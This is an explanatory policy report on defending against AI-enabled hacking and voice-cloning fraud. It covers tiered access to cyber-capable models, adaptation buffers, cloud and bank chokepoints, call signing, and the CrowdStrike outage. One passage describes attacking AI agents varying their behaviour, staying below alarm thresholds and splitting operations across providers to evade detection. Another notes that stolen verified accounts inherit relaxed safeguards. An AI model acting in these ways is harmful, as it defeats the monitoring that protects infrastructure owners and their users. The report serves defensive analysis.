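OpenAI preferred to give more defenders access, with different limits for different users. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three tiers. The public version of GPT-5.5 had the standard restrictions, a middle tier relaxed them for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber had the fewest. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure who had permission to test a system by attacking it.

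OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* illustrates the difference with a user's request for a demonstration of an attack on the React flaw. The public model declines to write an exploit and offers a tool for finding vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the middle tier writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

A filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish someone testing a patch from someone planning a break-in if both send the same request. Checking identities lets the provider refuse strangers while still serving the people who repair the software. However, a thief who takes over a verified defender's account also gets the defender's permissions, and the React2Keys campaign showed that stolen credentials are plentiful.

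OpenAI later faced the same choice as Anthropic with a stronger model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release, and Astra is now public.

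Ee and Kraprayoon see drawbacks in both companies' restrictions, which delay useful applications and divide organizations into those that have the best AI and those that don't. Outsiders also find it harder to check what a developer says about a model they can't use. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American firms, though much of the world's important software and equipment is elsewhere.

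### How long the delay lasts

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restrictions like these can only delay misuse. She is responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files and building safeguards into the models.

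Toner accepts the danger but thinks this plan would fail, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few organizations able to do it. But a task that at first needs a world-class computing center can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

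Toner therefore wants to use the gap before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen defenses. She supports keeping new models private for a while because that lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start before anyone has demonstrated the capability. Defenders missed that chance with Mythos Preview. In May 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed small coalitions much like Project Glasswing, which began 11 months later. After that proposal, defenders could have hired maintainers and set up update channels before the model existed.

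The length of the buffer for Mythos Preview depends on which kind of comparable model is counted as ending it. OpenAI had a comparable model almost at once. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step break-in without human help, although the networks were small and weakly defended. The public got a filtered model of similar strength in June. The most worrying kind, an unfiltered model that anyone can download, takes longer to arrive.

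Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag by eight months. Counted from early April, that would mean the buffer ends in early December 2026. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind, which is consistent with either estimate.

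The average lag across general capabilities may also be wrong for hacking. A developer might leave dangerous skills out of an open-weight model, or train it especially hard on programming, which helps with both attack and defense. Restricting access to a model may lengthen the lag, because competitors can't train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the buffer could also end without a new release, because, as Toner warns, somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

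Three months is too short for some defenses that eight months would allow. Suppose that a defense is ready on the first day of a buffer of B days, and that owners install it with a half-life of h days. When the buffer ends, the share of endpoints still unprotected is

2^(−B/h).

That share must halve at least every 37 days to fall to 1% within an eight-month buffer, or every 14 days within a three-month one. With the 26-day half-life of the React servers, about 0.2% would still be unprotected after eight months and about 9% after three. The real figures would be higher because of the slowest owners.

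| Defense | Time needed | Ready within eight months? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's filter for the React flaw | 3 days from the private report | Yes |
| Browser update | Half-life of 4 to 8 days for Chrome and Firefox in 2009 | Yes, for nearly all users |
| Patches on servers with the React flaw | Half-life of about 26 days, with thefts 11 months later | For most servers |
| Repair of DNA screening software | 10 months | No |
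| First authorized COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days from the genome | No |
| Full effect of the American DNA screening policy | 340 days from publication | No |

Some defenses miss the deadline even though they depend on only a few organizations. A chokepoint speeds up delivery, but it can't make up for a defense that takes most of a year to create or a rule that takes a year to apply. Work on those has to begin before the dangerous capability appears, or the buffer has to be longer.

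Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in early November, almost seven months after the restricted release. Even an owner who installed every update the day it came out would probably still have been exposed to them.

Ee and Kraprayoon use China's COVID-19 policy to warn about this. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many vulnerable older people remained unvaccinated, and the Chinese vaccines were weaker than the mRNA vaccines. Deaths surged when the controls ended. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls the present a "defender's window" that may soon close.

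Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. Defenders may run out of time if several new dangers arrive within a few years, or if power and water companies turn out to be very hard to protect. This serious weakness applies at least as much to a plan that relies on keeping models secret, because that plan has no other defense once a copy leaks.

### Rented computers as a second chokepoint

An attacker who has downloaded a model still needs hardware to run it. The largest open-weight models need several expensive processors, and the easiest way to get those for a few days is to rent them from a cloud company. Cloud companies can therefore be a second chokepoint after the developer has lost control of the model.

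Cloud companies could begin by checking who their customers are. In January 2021 a presidential order told the US Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and the department published a draft rule three years later. As with DNA screening, an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Identity checks also don't show what an honest-looking customer will do after renting the machine.

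Finding an attack in progress is harder for a cloud company than for the provider of a hosted model, which can read the requests sent to it. A cloud company normally doesn't look inside its customers' machines, but it can see how much computing power the machines use and where their traffic goes, and it receives complaints from victims. From this information, an agent probing thousands of websites may look much like a security company doing the same job with permission.

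Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to make this worse. Agents can vary their behavior, keep their activity below the level that triggers alarms, and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies now use. Attackers can also spread the steps of one operation across several models and cloud companies, so that no single company sees enough of the operation to recognize it.

The report proposes an exchange through which model providers, cloud companies and others would pool warnings about attacking agents and coordinate shutdowns. Shared warnings would help most against an attacker who moves to another company after each ban, because the next company could recognize the attacker sooner. The exchange doesn't exist yet, and its members would need a common format for alerts, which the report also proposes.

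Once a cloud company is sure that a rented machine is being misused, it can switch the machine off within minutes. But it has to reach that conclusion quickly, because the AI agents that Ezra and Zhang describe needed less than four hours to make their first break-in.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers are also a chokepoint. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented LAMEHUG, malware that ran on a victim's computer and queried an AI model for commands. It used Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, to reach an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face could cut off the accounts involved, and every infected computer that depended on them would stop getting new commands. The attackers could then set up the same model on their own machine. OpenAI wants governments to put security duties on services that host models, but these would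 not cover attackers who run the model themselves.

### Private and stolen computers

If the attacker owns the computers, no model provider or cloud company can switch them off. Police can seize the computers if they have jurisdiction and know where the machines are. Internet providers can block the computers' addresses, but the attacker can easily change them. Limits on chip exports don't help much against such an attacker. Toner thinks they can restrict who builds the enormous computing centers used to train the best models, but calls them useless against someone stacking eight processors in a basement.

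The remaining defenses are on the target's side. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots, decoy systems that attract attacking agents and record how they behave. A honeypot works wherever the agent comes from, and defenders elsewhere can use what it records. They also suggest giving legitimate agents a verifiable identity for dealing with critical infrastructure. A power company could then be more suspicious of an agent without one, but each company would benefit only after adopting the system itself.

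An attacker who takes over a company's cloud account inherits its identity check, its payment record and perhaps its access to powerful processors. The cloud provider can still stop the machines, but doing so may also shut down the customer's business. The provider therefore has a reason to contact the customer first, which gives the attacker more time. The customer may not notice the takeover until an unexpectedly large bill arrives.

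Normally only the owner of a hijacked office server can remove the intruder, and the owner of the React server in Japan took two days to notice several intruders. Home routers are far too weak to run a large AI model, but attackers can send their traffic through them. A company that traces the attack then finds the address of a household that doesn't know its router is involved.

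## Voice-cloning fraud: telephone networks, banks and the people called

Imitating a person's voice takes much less computing power than breaking into a company's network. Free models that run on a gaming computer can clone a voice from a short recording, so a fraudster doesn't need an account with an AI provider or a cloud company. But the call usually passes through telephone companies, and the money usually passes through banks.

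### One fraud and the points it passed

In early February 2025, fraudsters posing as Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff phoned some of the country's richest people. They used an AI imitation of Crosetto's voice and asked for about €1 million to free Italian journalists who had supposedly been kidnapped in the Middle East, according to Euronews (2025). Their targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, and members of the Beretta and Menarini families.

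Massimo Moratti, former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million in two transfers. LaPresse's *Milan Crosetto scam Moratti's money found in Dutch account* (2025) describes him as the only confirmed victim. The callers allegedly asked him for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025).

Defenses could have stopped the fraud at four points. The first was the voice-cloning tool, which the news reports don't identify. Companies that sell these tools can require proof that the speaker consented, but four of the six products Consumer Reports examined in early 2025 had no technical means of checking.

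The second point was the telephone network, where phone companies carry calls without checking who is speaking. The third was Moratti himself. Most of the other known targets apparently didn't pay.

The banks were the last point at which the fraud could be stopped. The callers had asked for payment to a Hong Kong account, but police found Moratti's money in the Netherlands, as Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025) reports. Police froze it within about a week of the transfers, so the thieves had been slow to move it.

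### How a phone company signs a call

Fraudsters often fake the number that the person they call sees, which is called spoofing. The American defense against it is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards that lets the caller's phone company vouch for the number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, explains the process in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026).

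1. The phone company gets permission to take part from a central administrator, then obtains a digital certificate from one of 11 approved organizations.
2. When a customer makes a call, the company gives it a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it knows neither.
3. The company puts the number, the grade and its own name into a short digital record, signs the record with a secret key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
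4. Any companies in between pass the record along with the call.
5. The company at the receiving end uses a public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record. It can then use the result in deciding whether to label the call as suspicious or block it.

This verifies the caller's number, not the voice. A fraudster who rents a phone number can get an A for a call that uses a cloned voice, because the number is the fraudster's. Signing makes it harder to display a ministry's number, but the caller can use an unfamiliar one and claim it is the minister's private phone. Calls made on apps such as WhatsApp don't go through the system.

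Even as a check on numbers, the grades are only partly reliable. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) finds that 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls (automated calls, many of them illegal), compared with 7.8% of calls with a C. But the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* describes about 75 investigations in which a suspicious call had an A despite showing a spoofed number.

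Signing does help investigators afterwards, because the signature identifies the company that vouched for the call, so they don't have to trace the call back through every company that carried it.

### Five years after the deadline

Congress passed the TRACED Act, which requires call signing, in December 2019. Phone companies had until June 30, 2021 to start signing calls on their internet-based networks, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), though many small companies had until 2022 or 2023.

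In August 2026, 54.8% of calls had a signature when they reached the receiving company, the highest share TransNexus had recorded and up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The figures cover calls to hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus's products, so the national share may differ. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* puts the signed share in 2025 at 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers but 17.5% between smaller carriers that still used older networks.

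Old equipment causes many of the gaps. The signature travels in the message that sets up an internet-based call, but older telephone switches use a different kind of message that has no place for it. If a call crosses one old switch, the signature is lost. A later company can add its own signature, but it usually doesn't know the caller and can't restore the original grade. In a hypothetical call through four companies, each with a 90% chance of using modern equipment, the signature would survive about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

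The FCC wrote in 2025 that as many as 57.2% of signed calls may lose their signatures on the way. This figure overstates the damage from old switches because it is the share of all calls that arrived unsigned, including calls that were never signed.

The law lets phone companies leave calls on their older networks unsigned until a suitable way to sign them is available. In April 2025 the FCC began considering whether to require one, and in March 2026 it changed other rules to speed up the retirement of old networks (FCC, 2026).

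Every ordinary phone call goes through a phone company, but thousands of companies share the telephone network, so it is less of a chokepoint than it appears. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs call signing, counts more than 1,900 participants. Each had to get a certificate, add signing to its network and decide how to grade its customers. The standards already existed when Congress passed the law, so the slow step was the decision to deploy, as it is with patches. In May 2026, FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty said that the law had called for "speedy implementation" and that companies had been working on it for roughly five years (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*).

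A stricter FCC rule got more companies to join by barring them from using another company's certificate. More than 550 signed up in 2025, mostly between June and September. Yet that September, the share of calls arriving with a signature was the lowest in 18 months, so the number of participants is a poor measure of coverage.

STI-GA can have a company's permission to sign calls withdrawn, but this rarely happens because of bad calls. In December 2024 the FCC ordered more than 2,000 registrations removed from a database that phone companies must be in. By the end of 2025, only seven companies had lost their signing permission as a result, while 99 lost it in 2025 for not paying their fees. In May 2026 the FCC proposed tighter rules for giving a call an A and more power to cut off companies that let illegal calls through.

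### How two email companies moved the senders

Email has a similar problem, because anyone can put a false address in the "from" line. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders would have to use standard methods to prove that a message came from their domain, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

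The rules took effect in February 2024, four months after the announcement, but senders had until June to add the unsubscribe button. In April, Google began rejecting some of the messages that broke the rules. By Google's count, Gmail users got 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook in May 2025, and Google began rejecting more messages that November.

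Two companies could get so many senders to change because they run so many of the inboxes. A shop whose newsletters don't reach Gmail loses a large part of its audience, so it has good reason to fix the problem immediately. No phone company can put the same pressure on callers. If one had refused all unsigned calls in August 2026, it would have blocked about 45% of calls, including many from doctors and schools. As long as unsigned calls get through, the companies that don't sign them have little reason to start.

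Email authentication has the same weakness as call signing. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like a real company's and authenticate every message correctly. The rules for bulk senders also don't apply to a fraudster who emails only ten finance managers.

### What banks can stop

A bank sees the payment no matter how the fraudster deceived the customer. The best data on this kind of fraud come from the United Kingdom, where banks call it authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the victim makes the transfer.

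One defense is for the customer's bank to ask the receiving bank, before a transfer, whether the payee name the customer entered matches the account. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that the largest British banking groups introduced this check from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions on the main payment systems. EU law has required a similar check in the euro area since October 2025, eight months after Moratti's transfers. The check might not have stopped those transfers, because the caller, who had already made up a story about a secret rescue, could also have given a false reason for an unfamiliar name.

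Banks can also delay payments, and since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold suspicious ones for up to 72 hours longer than before. Fraudsters depend on urgency, and a delay gives bank staff time to talk to the customer, which some staff call "breaking the spell." Branch staff can also call the police. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

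The third defense shifts losses from victims to banks and payment firms. Since October 7, 2024, British firms have had to refund most victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. As of June 2026, no other country required such refunds, according to Seers of Reuters.

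Frontier Economics, which evaluated the refund rule for the regulator, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023. This amounts to £73 million less a year, while the firms' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%. This pattern is consistent with refunds giving firms a reason to act, though the worst firms also had the most room to improve. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

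UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this, since losses from APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Many of the claims closed in 2025 came from investment scams that probably began before the rule. Frontier Economics' estimate, however, includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it can't show whether slow investment scams have become rarer.

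Some of the fraud has probably moved to payments abroad, which the refund rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase offset about half of the £73 million gain. Moratti would not have qualified for a refund under the British rule, because his money went to another country.

Most victims who qualify for a refund get it quickly. Firms refunded 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026 and closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). The refunded share of all domestic losses, including those from scams the rule doesn't cover, rose from 54% to 65%, according to Frontier Economics.

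A refund doesn't take the money back from the thief. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims, so Moratti's case was unusual. Guaranteed refunds could also make people careless, but there is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. The regulator planned to start consulting formally on the rules in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

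None of these figures counts cloned voices separately. The closest category is CEO fraud, in which someone pretends to be the victim's boss. Losses from it fell by 53% in 2025 to £5.6 million, the lowest on record, even though voice cloning was getting better and cheaper. Other impersonation scams also fell to record lows.

Scams that began with a call or text message caused 28% of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2025, compared with 45% in 2022. Part of this drop may not be real, because the share of losses with an unknown origin grew from 4% to 24%. Among losses with a known origin, the share fell from 47% to 37%.

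Phone companies can also help banks without verifying anyone's identity. British mobile networks now send banks real-time warnings through a project called Scam Signal. A large transfer looks much more suspicious when the customer is on a long call with a stranger.

### What the person called can do

Listening carefully is not a good defense. In a 2023 study, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who recognized the artificial speech 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

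Newer cloned voices are harder to recognize as artificial. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people took a cloned voice for the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Nadine Lavan and colleagues found the same year that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and only 62% of real ones to be human, so someone who hung up on every voice that sounded artificial would hang up on many real people.

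These experiments used strangers' voices. People may be better at recognizing a fake of their own daughter's voice, but they may also be frightened, and a phone line hides some of the flaws in an artificial voice.

There is little direct evidence on training people to resist voice fraud, and the evidence on training them to resist phishing emails is discouraging. Grant Ho and colleagues tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Trained employees fell for simulated attacks only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

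A better approach is to ask the caller something that an impostor wouldn't know. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Fortune (2024) also describes a failed attempt to imitate the head of the advertising company WPP on a Teams call, and a successful fraud in Hong Kong that cost a multinational company HK$200 million ($26 million).

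The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word to verify a caller's identity. This works however good the imitation is, if the family chose the word in advance and the person called remembers to ask for it. Hanging up and calling back on a known number needs no preparation. A fraudster can fake the number an incoming call displays, but a call to the real number normally reaches its owner.

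No published trial seems to have measured how much money secret words or callbacks save. Companies can require callbacks for large payments, which protects every employee who follows the rule, but families have to adopt the habit one at a time.

### Where the most money can be saved

| Defense | Who has to act | From final rule or announcement to start | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call signing in the United States | More than 1,900 phone companies | 18 months | 54.8% of calls arrive signed, five years after the deadline |
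| Email sender rules | Google and Yahoo, then each bulk sender | 4 months | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024 |
| Refunds in the United Kingdom | Banks and payment firms, 19 of which handle 95% of transfers | 10 months | Value of scams 21% lower in the first year |
| Secret words and callbacks | Each family or company | No general rule | None |

Only the banks' row measures money lost to fraud, and a new rule for banks would probably save the most money. A few firms handle nearly all transfers, and their checks work whether the fraudster used a cloned voice, an email or an app. The people called may well stop more attempts than the banks do, and most of the Italian targets did stop them, but the banks' figures leave out calls that end without a payment. Banks can't do much once a victim has paid in cash or gift cards, and cryptocurrency is a growing gap in their protection.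 British losses from scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025.

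## The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the case against central control

A defense run by a few firms can also fail for all of their customers at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small file to help its software detect a new kind of attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centers lost their dispatch systems.

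### How one file crashed the machines

Companies install CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, on their computers to watch for signs of a break-in. New versions go through long tests and a staged rollout, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that tell Falcon what to look for, 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Before the outage, these files went to all customers at once, so staying two versions behind did not protect a customer from a faulty file.

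The July file targeted attackers who misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) explains. The underlying mistake was almost five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reconstructs what happened:

1. In February, CrowdStrike gave Falcon a new way to inspect named pipes. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the program supplied only 20.
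2. The first four sets of instructions accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never looked for it. CrowdStrike's tests did the same and missed the problem.
3. One of the two new instructions in the July file required a particular value for the 21st piece. The software that checks files before release assumed that Falcon would supply all 21, and approved the file.
4. On customers' machines, Falcon looked for a 21st value that didn't exist. It read past the end of its list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed.

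Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error like this one stops the whole machine. In an ordinary program, the same error would have closed only that program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies accept this risk because software in the kernel can monitor everything on the machine, start before most malware does, and resist an intruder's attempts to switch it off. The early start made this failure worse, because many machines crashed again at each restart before they could download a corrected file.

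### Spread in 78 minutes, repaired over days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Machines that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. The file crashed an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, while the Code-Red worm infected about 2,000 a minute at its peak.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged to important organizations. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company protected 298 of the 500 largest American companies (the Fortune 500). The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

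ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, got its first reports of crashes at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had replaced the faulty file. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) counts 8,647 crashes among ECU Health's roughly 14,500 devices. Most of the crashed machines recovered after a restart because they downloaded the corrected file. The other 729 needed a technician, who started each one in a repair mode, entered a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and deleted the faulty file by hand. The hospitals' patient records stayed available partly because the crashes came at night, when many of the servers that deliver the records were idle.

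| Time after the release | State of the repairs |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike replaces the file |
| 32 hours | ECU Health's main hospital closes its command center |
| About 3 days | CrowdStrike introduces an automated repair |
| About 6 days | More than 97% of Falcon's Windows copies are online |
| About 11 days | About 99% are online, which is close to normal |

The last two figures compare all Windows copies of Falcon with the week before, including copies on machines that never crashed, so they overstate how many crashed machines were working again. If 2% of copies were still missing after six days, that was at least 170,000 machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Criminals also sent out fake repair manuals that contained malware.

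Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for failures at 2,232 American hospitals and found them at 759, or 34%. Of the outages they timed, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. At least 239 of the 1,098 services that failed were directly relevant to patients, including systems for fetal monitoring and for viewing scans. Internet scans can't show whether any patient was harmed. Tully and colleagues write that every affected computer needed manual repair. At ECU Health, however, about nine in ten did not, though someone usually had to restart them.

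Failures inside a provider's own network are easier to undo. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that engineers ended most of the disruption after about three hours by replacing one faulty file. Website owners did not have to repair anything, but they could do little to help themselves during the outage. Most of them couldn't log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page depended on the systems that had failed.

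### Attackers who take over an update channel

An attacker who takes over an update channel can reach as many machines as the company that runs it. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence added malicious code to updates for Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organizations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and the operation went undetected for about nine months. Checking the updates' signatures did not help because SolarWinds had signed them, and customers who updated promptly were in more danger than those who neglected their updates.

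For about six months in 2025, attackers hijacked some updates of Notepad++, a free text editor with millions of users. The security company Kaspersky found attacks on only about a dozen machines. In both cases the attackers chose a small share of the victims they could have reached, presumably to avoid attracting attention.

Other attackers try to steal as much as possible before someone stops them. In August 2025, thieves published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for programmers. They were available for just over five hours, but the theft and its aftermath exposed 2,180 accounts and 7,200 code repositories. In 2026, attackers similarly compromised LiteLLM, a package that many AI agent frameworks depend on. Ee and Kraprayoon report that the compromised package stole credentials from anyone who installed it.

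A hijacked update can also destroy data. In 2017, updates for a Ukrainian accounting program spread the NotPetya malware, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide, nearly twice the estimate for the CrowdStrike outage.

A programmer who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx. The same rule would have delayed the React patch until only a few hours before a genuine exploit began to circulate.

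Security products are attractive targets because they have broad access to the networks they protect. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in network edge devices, a category that includes firewalls.

### Where the remedies stand

CrowdStrike now releases its detection files in stages too. Customers can choose whether to get new files early or late, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). A hospital could, for example, update its office computers first and its operating room machines last. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 customers could also stay on a particular set of files, and Falcon could detect repeated crashes and automatically put the machine into a safe mode.

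Microsoft has also worked on the repair problem. Since 2025, a Windows 11 machine that can't start properly has been able to look for a fix over the internet, if its owner has left that feature on. This could spare technicians many visits after another failure like CrowdStrike's.

Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) stated that a first group of security companies was due to get a private test version of the necessary Windows features in July 2025. The general release came on November 17, 2026, 28 months after the outage. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that Windows now monitors activity itself and notifies the security program of relevant events, such as a change to a file. The program can then have Windows block them. Because the program runs outside the kernel, an error in it is much less likely to stop the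 machine.

Customers have to wait for their security companies to adopt the new features. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to have their first products ready by the end of 2026, CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027, and several others in the first half of that year. CrowdStrike says the features will "augment" its protection in the kernel. Falcon will therefore probably keep some code there, and a faulty file could still crash a machine.

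Keeping that code in the kernel has advantages. In a March 2026 article in Channel Dive, the Windows expert Pavel Yosifovich explains that kernel software can stop a malicious program before it does anything, whereas software outside the kernel could detect it only after it had started. The new features may narrow this gap. Software outside the kernel is also slower and easier for malware to switch off. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expects a mix of both kinds.

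These ideas were not new in 2024. At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, built a way to undo them automatically, and removed code from the kernel. CrowdStrike could have done the same years before its failure, but nobody required it to. Microsoft now makes gradual updates a condition of its partner program for security companies.

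The remedies do much less against a hijacked update. A staged rollout catches a faulty file because the first machines to receive it crash, but a file that quietly steals data may cause no visible problems at any stage.

### What a day's delay costs

A staged rollout tests new protection on a few machines while most go without it. Suppose a company protects a million machines and sends each file to 1% of them first and to the rest a day later. Suppose also that during that day attackers break into one in a thousand of the machines that lack the file.

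| | All machines at once | 1% first, the rest a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that crash if the file is faulty | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Machines broken into if the file is good | 0 | 990 |

Which method is better depends mainly on how often files are faulty. Let p be the chance that a file is faulty and C the cost of a crashed machine. Let a be the chance that attackers break into an unprotected machine during the delay, and B the cost of a break-in. The delay is worthwhile if, roughly,

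pC > aB.

In the example, a is 0.001. If a break-in does ten times as much damage as a crash, the delay is worthwhile only if more than one file in 100 is faulty.

CrowdStrike's files are faulty far less often than that. At 11 files a day for ten years, the company would have sent about 40,000, only one of which caused a disaster on this scale. Spread over all the files, the $5.4 billion loss comes to about $135,000 per file, or about $10.4 million a week. Dennis and colleagues cite an average cost of $10 million when a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its computers. If delaying every file by a day let through two more such attacks a week among all of CrowdStrike's customers, the delay would cost more than it saved.

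This calculation is rough, and it probably understates the case for caution. The $5.4 billion covers only Fortune 500 companies. Losing airlines, hospitals and emergency lines on the same morning may also do more harm than the same losses spread over ten years, because nobody is left to step in.

A much shorter delay would give most of the benefit. The July file crashed machines soon after they received it, so running it on 1% of machines for an hour would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. An hour's delay leaves the other machines exposed for only a twenty-fourth as long as a day's delay would. The owners of the machines updated first still take the risk for everyone else.

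### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Some critics object to a few organizations having so much power, and better testing would not satisfy them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a general case for decentralized defense in a November 2023 essay on what he called his techno-optimism. He named the idea "d/acc," where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

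Buterin argues that when attack is easier than defense, people either suffer frequent disasters or accept a powerful authority that watches everybody to prevent them. Small communities can protect themselves and stay free when defense is easier, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped it remain independent and largely self-governing. He thinks technology can give other places a similar advantage, so he wants to speed up inventions that protect people without putting a few organizations in charge.

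For biology, these inventions include cleaner indoor air and better vaccines. For computers, he favors encryption and cryptographic proofs, which let someone verify a claim without trusting whoever makes it. He treats misinformation separately because people usually agree on who the attacker is in a break-in but often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods, so a central defender would be deciding what is true. He prefers systems such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

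He likewise worries that one company or government might get so far ahead in AI that nobody could restrain it. In nine polls, he asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolize it, naming a different group each time. A majority chose the delay in every poll, though his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

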